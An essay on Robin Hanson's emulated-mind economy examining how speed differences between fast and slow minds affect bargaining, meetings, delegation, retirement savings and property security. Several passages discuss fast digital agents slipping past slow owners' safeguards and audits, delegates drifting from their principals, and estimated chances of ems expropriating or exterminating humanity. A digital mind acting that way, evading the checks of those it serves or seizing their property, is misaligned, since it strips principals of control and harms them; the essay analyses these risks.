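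In bargaining, a milli-em that considers an offer for one minute gives the other side nearly 17 hours. For a kilo-em, that is almost two years, in which it could study the milli-em's past decisions, consult lawyers and prepare an answer to every likely reply. One possible advantage for the milli-em is that delay hardly bothers it. If a kilo-em stalls for a subjective year, the milli-em waits about half a minute. But the kilo-em can avoid the boredom of stalling by pausing or doing something else. The milli-em also loses money by waiting, because returns on savings build up in objective time. If its savings sit idle while it thinks, each minute of thought leaves them about 1.6 per cent smaller than they would otherwise have been.

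The most important effect of low speed may be the loss of any chance to object. If a city of kilo-ems gives one objective day's notice before a decision becomes final, its citizens have 2.7 subjective years to comment, which is generous by their standards. A milli-em has 86 subjective seconds, hardly enough to read the proposal. To give it a subjective week, the city would have to wait about 19 objective years. Ordinary humans are better placed, but giving them a week's notice would still feel like a 19-year wait to the kilo-ems. So a slow mind might keep every formal right to be consulted, yet each decision could be carried out, and perhaps reversed, before it could reply.

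A slow mind could speed up briefly for important decisions, if it had the money and somebody warned it in time. It could also authorize a faster agent to object on its behalf. Both options depend on the cooperation of minds it cannot watch closely.

### Speed gaps and control

Sandberg's paper is mostly about computers and ordinary humans, but much of his analysis would apply equally to fast and slow ems. One source of speed's value is productivity, because a faster process produces more in a given time or frees time for something else. Many slow minds together can match the productivity of a fast one. They have much more trouble matching it on his other sources of value, which depend on when a result arrives.

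Some results are useful only before a certain event. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them, and an airbag's controller must decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. In other cases, only the first to finish is rewarded. Sandberg also draws on Bostrom's point that the value of a discovery is only the value of having the solution sooner than it would otherwise have come. If a kilo-em would solve a problem this afternoon, a team of milli-ems that would need ten years adds nothing by working on it, however good their solution.

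Speed also determines whether one system can control another. Someone who steers a boat too slowly corrects for where it was a moment ago, so the boat swings from side to side. Sandberg's political example is an empire whose army takes longer to reach a rebellious province than the province needs to prepare its defences. An em that owns a company could be in a similar position. A milli-em owner who checks the accounts once every subjective day does so every 2.7 objective years, and a kilo-em manager experiences about 2,700 subjective years between inspections.

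Automatic safeguards help somewhat. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices or volumes cross set limits, and a slow owner could leave similar instructions for freezing its accounts. Sandberg objects that such rules catch only events that somebody described beforehand, and can create a false sense of security about everything else. A fast manager who wanted to get around them would have plenty of time to find a way.

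Sandberg also expects differences in speed to widen other inequalities. In a contest where the fastest competitor takes nearly everything, it can be rational to buy more speed than would normally be profitable, at least until the slower competitors have left the market. Those who can't afford faster systems fall further behind, and newcomers have to buy speed before they can compete. The slowest participant also sets the pace of a conversation, which gives fast participants a reason to talk mostly to each other. Sandberg cites Hanson's em society as an extreme case of the resulting stratification. A mild case is an office worker who replies so slowly that colleagues stop consulting them.

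Sandberg thinks none of this is inevitable, because governments can require delays or limit response times, as some people have proposed for financial markets. Fast decisions can also be bad ones. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war of 40 years before, because traders who stopped to check would have been too late. But a fast mind can always wait for more information if waiting is worthwhile, so it has an advantage over a slow mind that cannot hurry when it needs to.

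### Speed races on the London Stock Exchange

Sandberg's argument is conceptual, but economists have measured the cost of a small delay in one real market. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, studied latency arbitrage. When an asset's price moves in one market, offers to trade the same or similar assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to accept these stale offers, while the traders who posted them race to cancel. The information is public, so winning depends almost entirely on arriving first.

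Earlier researchers had trouble measuring these races because standard market data leaves out the attempts that failed. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the full record of messages, including failed attempts, between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the large companies in the FTSE 350 index. It covered 43 trading days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages. The exchange's network stamped each message with the time it reached the network's outer edge, after which the trader could not speed it up.

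NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a short summary of a study, reports an average of 71,000 races a day, each lasting 79 millionths of a second. The winner most often beat the first loser by only five to ten millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 20 per cent of trading volume, though the average prize was only about £2, and six firms won 82 per cent of them.

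The slower traders bore much of the cost. Firms outside the top six had posted 58 per cent of the shares that racers took, but took only 20 per cent themselves. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act as a tax of about 0.5 basis points on other trading, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that ending the practice would cut investors' cost of liquidity, broadly the cost of trading immediately, by 17 per cent. Extrapolated to share markets worldwide, the prizes total about $5 billion a year, and their sensitivity tests give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

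This evidence is mixed for slow ems. A lead too small for any human to notice was enough to win, and most of the winnings went to a handful of firms, as one would expect if the rewards of speed depend more on rank than on skill. Yet the slower investors were not ruined. Aquilina and colleagues think the tax is small enough for ordinary households to ignore in their savings decisions, and they note that the wider move from human to electronic trading made markets cheaper to use. Investors pay the tax only when they trade, which suggests that a slow mind could own assets quite safely in a fast market if it rarely had to trade.

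The comparison with high-speed trading is weakest on influence. The owners of fast trading systems and the regulators who can change the rules think at the same speed as everyone else. In an em economy, the owners, lawyers and regulators might all be kilo-ems. Traders in the London races also compete only to react first to a price, while a kilo-em would also be faster at planning, persuasion and everything else that takes thought. The study therefore probably understates what a slow em would lose.

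The remedy does not carry over well either. Aquilina and colleagues favour designs such as frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them together, so that a tiny lead no longer matters. The interval can be too short for humans to notice, but no interval would suit both kilo-ems and milli-ems. If an exchange collected orders for an objective hour, kilo-ems would wait six subjective weeks between trades, while milli-ems would still have only 3.6 subjective seconds to respond to the news.

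### Work that slow minds could do

Some jobs benefit little from speed. Sandberg points out that planning a car journey by computer became good enough once it took less than a minute, and that further speed only added convenience. A forest or a reservoir, like the supertanker in Hanson's example, may need only occasional decisions.

But a fast mind could do the same job by pausing until an instrument woke it. It would then use no more computing than a slow mind, and could react quickly in an emergency. A slow mind is better only when the job needs continuous attention and emergencies are rare. At ordinary rates, a milli-em would also earn only about one day's pay in an objective year.

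Work with ordinary humans is more promising for ems near human speed. A nurse, teacher or salesperson has to talk at the customer's pace, and humans as a group might still be rich enough to be good customers. But a milli-em is far too slow for this, since it would need nearly three hours to speak a ten-second sentence.

Long memory is another possible advantage. Two objective years into the em era, a milli-em that had been running since the start would remember the era's beginning as something that happened that morning, while for a kilo-em it would be two thousand years ago. However, Hanson expects ems to record their lives, and a historian could wake an archive copy made in the first week and question it at any speed, so a witness who had stayed awake throughout would have little scarcity value.

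Slow minds would probably be most useful as long-term trustees. Hanson thinks they might have a reputation for taking a longer and broader view, and that a few would manage capital for long-term payoffs. They would also need replacing less often. If minds become inflexible after about three subjective centuries, as Hanson suggests, a fund that lasted two objective years would need six or seven kilo-em trustees in succession, and each handover could bring mistakes or a change of purpose. A single milli-em could serve for the whole period and age by less than a day.

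A fund could get some of the same continuity by starting a fresh copy of one trusted kilo-em every few months. A slow trustee could not pick investments in an economy that doubled in the time it took to read a report, so it would have to leave that to fast agents and face the problems of supervising them. Sandberg's description of how governments work suggests a more realistic division of labour. Constitutions change slowly, laws faster and policies faster still, and this works as long as each layer can keep track of the next. A slow trustee might similarly decide what a fund is for, and appoint somewhat faster minds to watch the still faster ones that trade. Such a trustee could have real influence, but few would be needed, because one can serve a very large number of owners.

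## How slow and fast minds could meet, and what a meeting costs

If a slow trustee wants to question a fast manager, the trustee could speed up for a while, or the manager could slow down. They could also exchange messages, send copies or use a go-between. This section compares these options using the example of a meeting of one subjective hour between a milli-em and a kilo-em, whose usual speeds differ by a factor of a million.

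| Speed of the meeting | Objective length | What the milli-em spends | What the kilo-em gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilo-em speed | 3.6 seconds | 42 days of its usual running budget, all at once | Nothing beyond the hour itself |
| Human speed | 1 hour | The same 42 days' budget, within an hour | About 42 subjective days |
| Milli-em speed | 42 days | The same 42 days' budget, at the usual rate | About 114 subjective years |

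The milli-em's computing bill is the same in every row, because an hour of thought costs about the same at any speed in the proportional range. A slower meeting therefore saves the milli-em almost nothing and takes much more of the kilo-em's time. Even at human speed, the kilo-em would lose six weeks and the milli-em's bill wouldn't fall. So meetings would tend to take place at the faster party's speed.

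Each side pays for one hour of its own computing, but the burden is unequal because the milli-em normally spends far less. For the kilo-em, the hour costs what it normally spends in 3.6 seconds. For the milli-em, it uses up about a ninth of the thinking it can afford in a year. Hanson likewise expects line managers to speed up when they meet a very fast boss, and the slower partner in a couple to speed up for the faster one.

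### Speeding up the slow mind

An em might not need to move to different hardware for a modest increase in speed. Hanson expects some em hardware to be able to vary its speed temporarily, and he suggests that short bursts could be cheap if the hardware can absorb the extra heat. This might work for an em that speeds up eightfold. But a milli-em that joined a kilo-em for a subjective hour would give off at least six weeks' worth of its normal heat in 3.6 seconds, so it would almost certainly need different hardware.

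Moving there could take much longer than the meeting itself, which would last 3.6 seconds. A mind that fills 1,000 terabytes would take about two hours and 13 minutes to travel over a link that carries a trillion bits a second. The milli-em would hardly notice, since it would miss about eight seconds of its usual experience, but the kilo-em would live through three months between the visitor's departure and its arrival. Somebody would also have to pay for fast memory while it filled up.

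A milli-em that expected regular meetings could keep a dormant copy of itself near the kilo-ems and update it by sending only what had changed. These updates would probably be small, because a milli-em changes slowly. Storing the copy would cost little if the base speed is a few millionths of human speed. If the base speed is nearer a thousandth of human speed, the milli-em would do better to save its business for a few long visits.

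The cost of a meeting also depends on when the milli-em pays for it. Suppose its budget is fixed, the economy doubles every month, and savings and loans both carry interest at that rate. If the milli-em pauses beforehand and saves its computing budget, it can afford the hour after about 29 days. If it borrows the money and pauses afterwards, it needs more than four months to repay the loan. A slow mind with about a month's notice can therefore attend quite cheaply, but one that gets an urgent summons may have to miss months of events.

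The largest risk probably comes from the host, who controls the fast hardware and could secretly copy the visiting milli-em or pause it mid-sentence while the other side worked out a reply. The milli-em would have no direct way to notice the pause.

### Slowing down the fast mind

The kilo-em can avoid giving up 114 years by sending a copy to the slow meeting while it carries on with its work. The copy uses one hour of computing and 42 days of storage. The storage costs as much as 25 seconds of thought if the base speed is seven millionths, and as much as 40 minutes if it is 1/1,500. This is a cheap way to meet if only hardware is counted, and the milli-em doesn't have to move.

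When the copy returns, its original is 114 years older. Hanson estimates that a career lasts a century, so the original has probably retired. The milli-em has spent an hour getting to know someone whose promises may no longer bind anyone who is still working. A copy that meets at human speed returns to an original only 42 days older.

A slow visit makes more sense when it doesn't have to produce a decision. A kilo-em that was about to retire could slow down to see an old friend and then stay slow, at no extra cost. Milli-ems might get much of their company and news from these recent retirees.

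Ordinary humans are in a more awkward position than milli-ems, despite being a thousand times faster. A milli-em with enough money can run at kilo-em speed for an hour, but a human can't, however rich. Unless the human becomes an em, the fast party has to slow down to human speed, giving up 42 subjective days at its usual speed for each hour of the meeting, or go to the trouble of sending a copy.

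*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), a novel written in the same year as Hanson's first paper on ems, works out a similar problem. Its "Copies" are scanned people, and even the best available computers run them seventeen times slower than a living brain. To a Copy that wanted to walk around the outside world in a robot body, human activity would be a "lightning-fast blur". Since no Copy can reach a living person's speed, the living have to slow down to meet one.

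Two poor Copies, Peer and Kate, meet a living software architect named Malcolm Carter at a slowdown of sixty, so every minute of conversation takes an hour of his day. Carter asks to keep the meeting short because he doesn't like to stay connected for more than 24 hours at a stretch, which is 24 minutes for them. His walk to the door at the end takes fifteen minutes of real time. Peer doubts that a busy man would stay for it, and suspects that Carter has been holding two or three other meetings at once while a software mask moved his face. He and Kate can't tell how much of Carter's attention they had.

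Peer and Kate also depend on a world market for computing and run on whichever processors are cheapest. Shortly before they discuss Carter's offer, a weather-control project buys so much capacity that Peer is paused for more than ten hours. A similar price spike could interrupt any meeting on rented hardware, but it would be more likely to interrupt one at milli-em speed, which lasts 42 days, than one at kilo-em speed, which takes seconds.

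Egan's Copies can also gain speed by simulating less, and they run fastest when they give up their virtual bodies. In one scene, a man shuts down parts of his Copy's model so that the Copy gets six hours' sleep in ten hours of real time. Full simulation, at a slowdown of seventeen, would have taken 102 hours. The Copy is furious that the man altered him without asking. An em in Hanson's scenario would probably gain less this way, because most of its computation goes to simulating the brain itself.

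### Exchanging messages

Messages let each side keep its own speed and stay on its own hardware. Suppose the hour consists of ten rounds, and each side spends six minutes per round reading and writing. The kilo-em finishes its six minutes in about a third of a second. The milli-em needs just over four days, which the kilo-em experiences as more than eleven years. The full exchange takes 42 days, the same as a meeting at milli-em speed, but the kilo-em can do other things between messages.

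To the milli-em, answers seem to arrive instantly. They can also be extremely well prepared, since the kilo-em could work on each reply for a subjective year without making the milli-em wait long. The milli-em might even find this a pleasant way to consult an expert. The exchange is harder for the kilo-em, which has to wait eleven years for an answer and still remember why it asked the question.

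The milli-em could reduce the number of rounds by writing longer letters that cover several possible answers, for example by saying what it would accept if the other side refused its first offer. This only works for replies it can foresee. Messages work much better when the speed gap is smaller. If one em runs eight times as fast as the other, the faster em waits 48 subjective minutes for a reply that takes the slower one six minutes, which is no worse than office email.

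### Sending a fast copy

The milli-em could instead make a copy of itself, run the copy at kilo-em speed for the meeting, and read the copy's report afterwards. The original stays where it is, so a hostile host can seize only the copy, though the copy has all the original's memories up to that day. The meeting again uses 42 days of the milli-em's computing budget.

Only a rich slow mind, or a very large group of poor ones, could afford to keep such a delegate permanently. A milli-em's computing budget for a year would run a kilo-speed copy for about 32 objective seconds. A million milli-ems could support one full-time delegate if they gave up their entire running budgets, and 100 million could do so if they gave up 1 per cent each.

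A milli-em would take a week to hear a ten-minute report from its delegate, and in that week the kilo-em on the other side of the deal would live through 19 years. So the delegate would usually have to decide on the spot, and the milli-em would need to trust its judgement.

After one hour the copy should still be very close to the original. But in a negotiation lasting an objective month, a kilo-speed delegate would live 83 years while its original lived 44 minutes. By then the delegate might have friends and interests of its own among the fast minds, and it might represent them better than it represented the milli-em.

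Replacing the delegate with a fresh copy of the original would limit this drift. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a similar way to keep workers motivated, in which an employer replaces a tired copy with a snapshot taken when it was rested. A milli-em that replaced its delegate after each of the delegate's subjective days would go through about 30,000 of them in a month. None would drift far, but each would have to learn the history of the talks from its predecessors' notes, while the kilo-em it was meeting could remember all of it.

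Drift might also begin as soon as the copy wakes up. In *Permutation City*, Paul Durham makes Copies of himself for an experiment and believes that they will share his determination to finish it. The first four end their own lives within fifteen subjective minutes, and the fifth finds that his resolve has gone now that he is the one inside the computer. Durham had never accepted the earlier Copies' claims to know his mind better than he did. The fifth soon concludes that he and Durham have different problems and goals.

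*Introduction* is more optimistic about the same moment, because ems remember agreeing to the purpose they were copied for and so more readily accept their place in the world. A working em would also have made many short-lived copies and know how they behave. A slow mind sending its first delegate in years would have less experience to rely on, and it seems at real risk of repeating Durham's mistake.

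Merging the delegate's memories back into the original would remove the need for a report. Sotala points to research on "mind coalescence", the joining of previously separate minds. But memories presumably depend on connections spread through the brain, and two copies with different experiences will have changed different connections, or the same ones in different ways. Nobody knows how to combine those changes. Hanson assumes that ems' minds allow only small tweaks, which seems to rule out merging in his scenario.

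After the one-hour meeting, the milli-em hardly needs to merge with its copy. The original experiences less than four milliseconds during the 3.6 seconds its copy is away, so the copy could slow down and take its place with almost nothing lost. This would be harder to accept after a month-long negotiation, because the milli-em would be replacing itself with someone 83 years older. A kilo-em that sent a slow copy would have the reverse problem, because the original would have gained 114 years of memories while the copy gained an hour.

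### Using a go-between

A mediator could listen to the milli-em at its own speed, then speed up and explain the milli-em's case to the kilo-em. Neither party would have to change speed, but the wait would be just as long. If the milli-em talks for half an hour, the mediator is busy for three weeks of calendar time, and the kilo-em lives through 57 years before hearing a word. A recording would be better, since the mediator could sleep until the milli-em had finished and then play it back quickly.

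Somebody must also pay the mediator. The kilo-em lives through much more in a year than the slow mind does, so it has far more occasions for disputes and could bring more repeat business. A mediator that depended on fees might therefore be careful not to annoy the fast side.

Hanson describes a sealed computer, which he calls a safe, that would do part of a mediator's job. Two ems each put a short-lived copy inside. The copies can talk freely and share secrets, but only one bit of information comes out, such as a yes or a no. This lets one em show another that the second would agree if it knew what the first knows.

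In the example, the two copies could run at kilo-em speed and reach a verdict in 3.6 seconds. The milli-em would pay for its copy's hour, as before, but could take in the answer immediately instead of spending a week on a report. But it wouldn't learn the reasons, and a single bit can't convey a counter-offer. Both sides would also have to trust whoever built the safe. This method seems best suited to a final decision on terms that somebody has already written down.

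### Signal delay

Even two minds at the same speed can't talk naturally if their brains are too far apart. Suppose people begin to notice a delay when a signal takes more than 0.1 subjective seconds to make a round trip. For minds at speed *s*, the greatest comfortable distance is then the speed of light multiplied by 0.1 seconds, divided by 2*s*. This is 15,000 kilometres for humans, 15 kilometres for kilo-ems and 15 million kilometres for milli-ems. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the practical distances on Earth would be about a third shorter.

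A milli-em could therefore chat with another milli-em anywhere on Earth, or on the Moon, without noticing a delay. Conversations with Mars at its closest would have a noticeable but tolerable pause of about a third of a second. Slow minds could live wherever land and cooling were cheap and still talk easily with the whole slow population. Kilo-ems could talk without a noticeable delay only within their own city.

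The larger circle doesn't help the milli-em meet a kilo-em, because it shrinks as soon as the milli-em speeds up. If the milli-em rented fast hardware 1,000 kilometres away, every exchange would have a pause of almost seven subjective seconds. A conversation with 200 exchanges would take about 22 minutes longer. From the other side of the world, the pause would be more than two minutes. The milli-em could accept the delay, or move its brain into the kilo-em's city and pay higher rent there.

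The 15-kilometre figure depends heavily on how much delay people will accept. In the post *Henson On Ems*, Hanson discusses a scenario by the engineer Keith Henson, in which about 30 million ems run a million times faster than humans inside a sphere 300 metres in radius. Henson gets that radius from a delay limit of two subjective seconds. The same limit would let kilo-ems talk across 300 kilometres. Henson thinks such limits would split ems into separate cultures, but Hanson objects that the range of delay-free talk has not set the size of cities or cultures so far. People have long shared laws, religions and markets with others they could reach only by letter.

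### Why speeds would clump

The expense of meetings between minds that run at different speeds helps to explain why Hanson expects speeds to clump. Sotala points out that a mind running even 10 per cent faster than another gains more than an extra month in a year. Two friends with that mismatch would have to keep adjusting their speeds to talk, and the faster one would slowly grow older than the other. It would be simpler to agree on a standard speed.

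If the standard speeds were fewer and further apart, each em would have more potential companions but would more often run at a speed that didn't suit its job. Hanson gives no strong reason for his factor of eight between speeds, so the number is best read as a guess. At that spacing, a milli-em and a kilo-em are about seven steps apart. An em that speeds up by one step for an hour spends as much as it would in eight hours at its usual speed, which it could afford for an occasional meeting. Each further step multiplies the cost by eight, so ems would probably deal mostly with others at their own speed or the next one. Hanson thinks cities may divide into regions for different speeds, and that the speed groups would develop different cultures.

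The poorer Copies in *Permutation City* meet in Slow Clubs, where everyone agrees to run at the pace of the slowest person present. Slowing down to meet, rather than speeding up, works for them because their speeds differ little and they can't afford to run faster. If a Copy with a slowdown of 30 spends an hour with one whose slowdown is 67, it gives up only a little over an hour of extra thinking time. It also spends less on computing while it runs at the slower pace.

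Retired ems could easily follow the club's rule, since they have no deadlines and want their savings to last. A working kilo-em could not, because if one member ran at milli-em speed, each hour of the meeting would take up 114 years at the kilo-em's usual speed. Slow minds might therefore have a good social life among themselves but very little contact with anyone who still worked.

### Who can read whom

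Hanson expects the slower mind in a meeting to be easier to read. When both keep their usual speeds, a look of annoyance that crosses a milli-em's face for half a subjective second lasts more than eight minutes by an outside clock, and a kilo-em could study it for almost six subjective days. The kilo-em could also lose its temper, calm down and prepare a friendly answer before the milli-em saw anything.

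Meeting at the same speed removes most of this advantage, which gives the milli-em another reason to pay for faster hardware. But the kilo-em could cheat by secretly running eight times faster during the conversation. This would give it eight seconds to consider each second of talk, and would use seven extra hours of computing per hour of conversation. Custom might also make the slower party reveal more. In Hanson's account, subordinates may have to let a boss read their emotions directly from their hardware, while the boss keeps its own hidden.

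Masks weaken the argument somewhat. Hanson expects ems to use software that hides their feelings from outsiders, and slow minds could use it too. In *Permutation City*, Peer walks across the room to escape Kate's gaze while he decides whether to join her in a risky plan. He shows her an image of himself still sitting in a chair, and she doesn't see him go, though they are running at the same slow speed. Kate remarks elsewhere that slowdown, filters and masks make it hard to judge anyone.

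A mask can't hide how long somebody takes to answer, though, and a kilo-em could learn a good deal from a hesitation that lasts for days. For an even conversation, the milli-em would need a host that both sides trusted and that ran them on the same kind of hardware and recorded their speeds.

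## Whether slow minds could keep their wealth and safety

Few slow minds would be trustees, and most would live on the returns from small funds they owned. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, describes such investment income as the alternative to erasure for an em that can no longer support itself by working.

For illustration, suppose that savings double every month, as Hanson's economy does, and that hardware prices stay constant. A fund growing at that rate could pay out about 8.3 times its own value over a year without shrinking. An em at speed *s* costs *k*(*s* + *b*) per objective year, where *k* is the cost of computing at human speed and *b* is the base speed. To run for ever, it therefore needs a fund of

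*W* = *k*(*s* + *b*) / 8.3

The table leaves out storage and measures the fund by the running costs of the kilo-em that saves it.

| Speed in retirement | Running costs to save, in objective time | The same, in subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 days | 120 years |
| 1 | 1 hour 3 minutes | 44 days |
| 1/1,000 | 3.8 seconds | 1 hour 3 minutes |

A kilo-em could hardly afford to retire at its working speed, because it would need savings equal to 120 subjective years of running costs, which is more than it spends on itself in a whole career. To live at human speed forever, it would need to save about one objective hour of those running costs, or 0.12 per cent of its costs over a subjective century. That seems affordable even if wages barely cover hardware. But a spur that works for one subjective hour would have to earn about twice what its hardware costs to retire as a milli-em.

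Storage adds little to the cost of a human-speed retirement, but it can add substantially to the cost of a milli-em's. If the base speed is 1/1,500 of human speed, the milli-em's fund rises from 63 minutes of running costs to 105 minutes. If the base speed is 1/30 of human speed, the fund rises to about 36 hours of running costs, which is still a tiny part of a century.

### What spending does to a share of wealth

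If a human-speed retiree spends all its investment returns, its fund stays the same size while the economy doubles every month. Its share of total wealth halves each month and after a year is 1/4,096 of what it was. A milli-em runs at a thousandth of human speed, so with the same fund it spends only a thousandth of its first month's returns and reinvests the rest.

If a mind spends a fraction *f* of its initial returns and never raises its spending, it keeps (1 − *f*) + *f*/2ⁿ of its original share after *n* months.

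| Retiree | Part of initial returns spent | Fund after a year | Share of wealth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, one hour's savings | All | Unchanged | 1/4,096 |
| Human speed, two hours' savings | Half | About 2,050 times larger | 50 per cent |
| Milli-em, one hour's savings | A thousandth | About 4,090 times larger | 99.9 per cent |

With storage included, the milli-em still loses less than 1 per cent of its share unless the base speed is very high. At a base speed of 1/30, it would lose about 3.4 per cent. The second row shows that an em can also keep its share by saving more, but running slowly is easier for an em whose career is already over.

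The milli-em lives through less than nine hours in that year, and by the end its fund could pay for permanent life at about four thousand times human speed. Slow retirement could therefore be a stage before a fast one. If prices and returns behaved this way, any retiree with modest savings could wait a year and become rich in hardware. It would still own the same small fraction of the economy, because the rest of the economy would have grown just as much.

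Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib (2016), disagree about whether such wealth brings influence. Hanson calls ordinary humans marginalised in the em era. Caplan replies that nobody would call subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, because they would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. In a comment under the review, Hanson asks how much control stockholders have over public firms today.

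Hanson's argument in this exchange is stronger for milli-ems. Slowness can preserve a mind's wealth while removing most of its say in how that wealth is used. A human shareholder who dislikes a board can help replace it within a small part of the directors' careers. A milli-em would experience only 53 minutes while a kilo-em director worked for a subjective century. The milli-em's shares might keep all their value while the firm's managers, products and purposes changed many times.

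### Returns, prices and taxes

The weakest assumption is probably that the economy would double every month. Caplan thinks bottlenecks such as zoning rules and scarce natural resources would prevent this, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's present growth rate. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and to industry. In a rejoinder, also on Econlib (2016), Caplan calls one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that ems, if they arrived, would bring monthly doubling.

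Even if Caplan is right, ems could still afford to retire at slow speeds. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson says the economy now doubles about every 15 years. If ems cut that to seven and a half years and savings grew at the same rate, a kilo-em would need almost 11 subjective years of running costs to retire at human speed, which is a serious burden. To retire as a milli-em, it would need only about four subjective days of those costs. Its share of wealth would also be easier to keep, because even an owner who spent all its returns would take seven and a half years to lose half its share.

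Investment returns might also differ from the economy's growth rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain why expected growth normally raises interest rates: people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders can charge more. This effect looks weak among working ems, who would mostly stay near subsistence while their numbers grew. High returns would instead have to come from factories that really could duplicate themselves in a month.

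Thrifty slow owners could push returns down. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *How Will More Retirees Affect Investment Returns?*, retirees today spend their wealth much more slowly than theory predicts, so a larger retired population adds to saving and lowers returns. Milli-ems would be an extreme case. But in an em economy extra saving could fund more factories and workers, so returns need not fall until something that factories can't copy, such as land or energy, runs short. If owners reinvested everything and workers spent all their wages, capital would necessarily grow at the rate of return.

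Scarce land and energy would hurt retirees more directly by making ems more expensive to run. If running costs doubled every two months while savings doubled every month, a permanent retirement would need a fund twice as large. If running costs also doubled every month, no fund would last forever, and the one-hour fund would buy 44 days at human speed or 120 objective years as a milli-em. Slow minds have some protection from these rising costs because they can live far from crowded city centres.

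Taxes and fees reduce a milli-em's share of wealth far more than its living costs do. If the economy kept doubling monthly, a tax of 10 per cent of returns would cut that share to about 44 per cent of its starting level in a year. A fee of 1 per cent of returns would cut it by 8 per cent, about eighty times as much as living costs would.

Another assumption is that outsiders can invest in whatever is growing. Hanson expects private firms to get more support in the em economy, and such firms might not sell shares to outsiders. A slow owner with a stake in every public firm would then keep its share of the public market, but its share of all firms combined would shrink.

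### Managers whom the owner cannot watch

A milli-em can't manage its own investments, for the reasons already given, so a dishonest manager could take roughly as much as the 1 per cent fee above. The milli-em would struggle to notice theft on that scale in a fund that had grown four-thousandfold between two inspections.

A slow mind could hire a fast auditor. Suppose a kilo-em checks the accounts for eight subjective hours every objective day and charges only the cost of its hardware. The work would take about 29 objective seconds, but it would cost a third of the returns on a fund that could support one mind at human speed. An owner of such a fund who paid the whole bill would lose a third of its share of wealth. If a thousand such owners pooled their money, each would lose about 0.03 per cent. Slow owners would therefore have a strong reason to invest together and to choose simple holdings,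 such as a small share of every asset, so that the auditor would only have to confirm that the assets were still there.

In Hanson's scenario, ems would most naturally pool their money within a clan, his word for all the copies of one original human. He expects clans to manage finances as a unit and ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. A retired copy could leave its savings with working copies who remember the same childhood and expect to need the same arrangement soon. This is probably the best protection a slow em would have. It would be less reliable if the clan came under competitive pressure, because the working members could always claim that a new team of workers needed the money more urgently. Ordinary humans have no such clan unless they have been scanned.

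In their tentative *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that engineers will eventually be able to design and inspect an agent's motives, so that an owner could have a highly aligned agent. Such an agent would help a milli-em more than any number of audits. Hanson's ems can be tweaked only slightly, though he thinks they could read the surface of one another's minds, which might at least expose a manager already planning to steal.

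### How much life an era allows

A slow mind must also survive long enough to spend its fund. If the em era lasts *T* objective years, a mind at speed *s* experiences *sT* subjective years. If instead a collapse that would destroy the mind and its backups has the same chance *p* of happening each objective year, the mind can expect to live roughly *s*/*p* more subjective years. The right-hand column below uses a chance of 1 per cent a year, purely as an example.

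| Mind | Life during a two-year era | Expected life at a yearly risk of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Kilo-em | 2,000 years | 100,000 years |
| Human speed | 2 years | 100 years |
| Milli-em | 17.5 hours | About 37 days |
| Micro-em | About 1 minute | About 53 minutes |

A level of danger that a kilo-em could reasonably ignore would leave a milli-em with about five subjective weeks to live. *Introduction* acknowledges that although ems can live as long as their civilization does, the subjective lifespans of humans and slow retirees depend mainly on that civilization's stability, and a collapse or big revolution could kill them.

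Slow living is still a sensible gamble if returns are high enough. An em whose savings earn nothing should spend them quickly, because slowness gives it no extra life and exposes it to danger for longer. But if savings doubled every month and a retiree faced a 30 per cent chance of destruction in a year, waiting that year would give it a 70 per cent chance of affording some 4,000 times as much life. Many minds would risk part of their savings on that bet, but not all.

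The bet would also outlast the em era, whose conditions make it attractive. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says he doesn't know what would follow the em era, but that humans and em retirees would care greatly about it. On Overcoming Bias, he says biological humans should worry about this most, because the next era might change even faster. A milli-em would reach that era within a subjective day, so good treatment in the em economy would matter mostly as a way of getting there safely.

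### Upheavals at digital pace

Bostrom and Shulman consider what would happen if wars, revolutions and expropriations stayed as frequent as they have been historically, but on digital rather than biological timescales. A human would then have to survive an implausible number of them to reach a normal age. For illustration, if a society of kilo-ems had one upheaval large enough to threaten property every 100 subjective years, there would be ten per objective year, or 800 in an 80-year human life. A milli-em would face one about every 53 minutes of its own time.

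A slow mind that goes through 20 upheavals in two objective years has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its property only if the risk of losing it in each upheaval is no more than about half of 1 per cent. For a human living 80 years with upheavals at the same rate, the limit would be about one in 7,600. Few property systems in history have been that reliable.

Caplan makes a similar calculation in his review. He says that if each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40 per cent. That assumes about 100 generations a year. A kilo-em society lives through 1,000 subjective years in a human year, or 40 generations of 25 years, which gives a chance of 18 per cent. If a generation is instead a century-long career, the chance is 5 per cent. Over a two-year era the figures are 33 and 10 per cent, so the correction weakens Caplan's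 point but doesn't remove it.

Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan complained that this left his argument unanswered. When the two debated in public later that year, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year at 30 per cent. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent. By then their numbers were fairly close, though Caplan was working out what followed from Hanson's picture. Caplan himself expects employers to select ems so docile that they would pose no serious threat. Their docility would be less reassuring if the employers themselves wanted the property.

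The calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats the risk in each generation as independent, when much of the risk may depend on whether em institutions are sound in the first place. If there were a 5 per cent chance that they were unsound and a 95 per cent chance that they were sound, most of the danger would come early, and surviving the first few months would be good evidence of safety.

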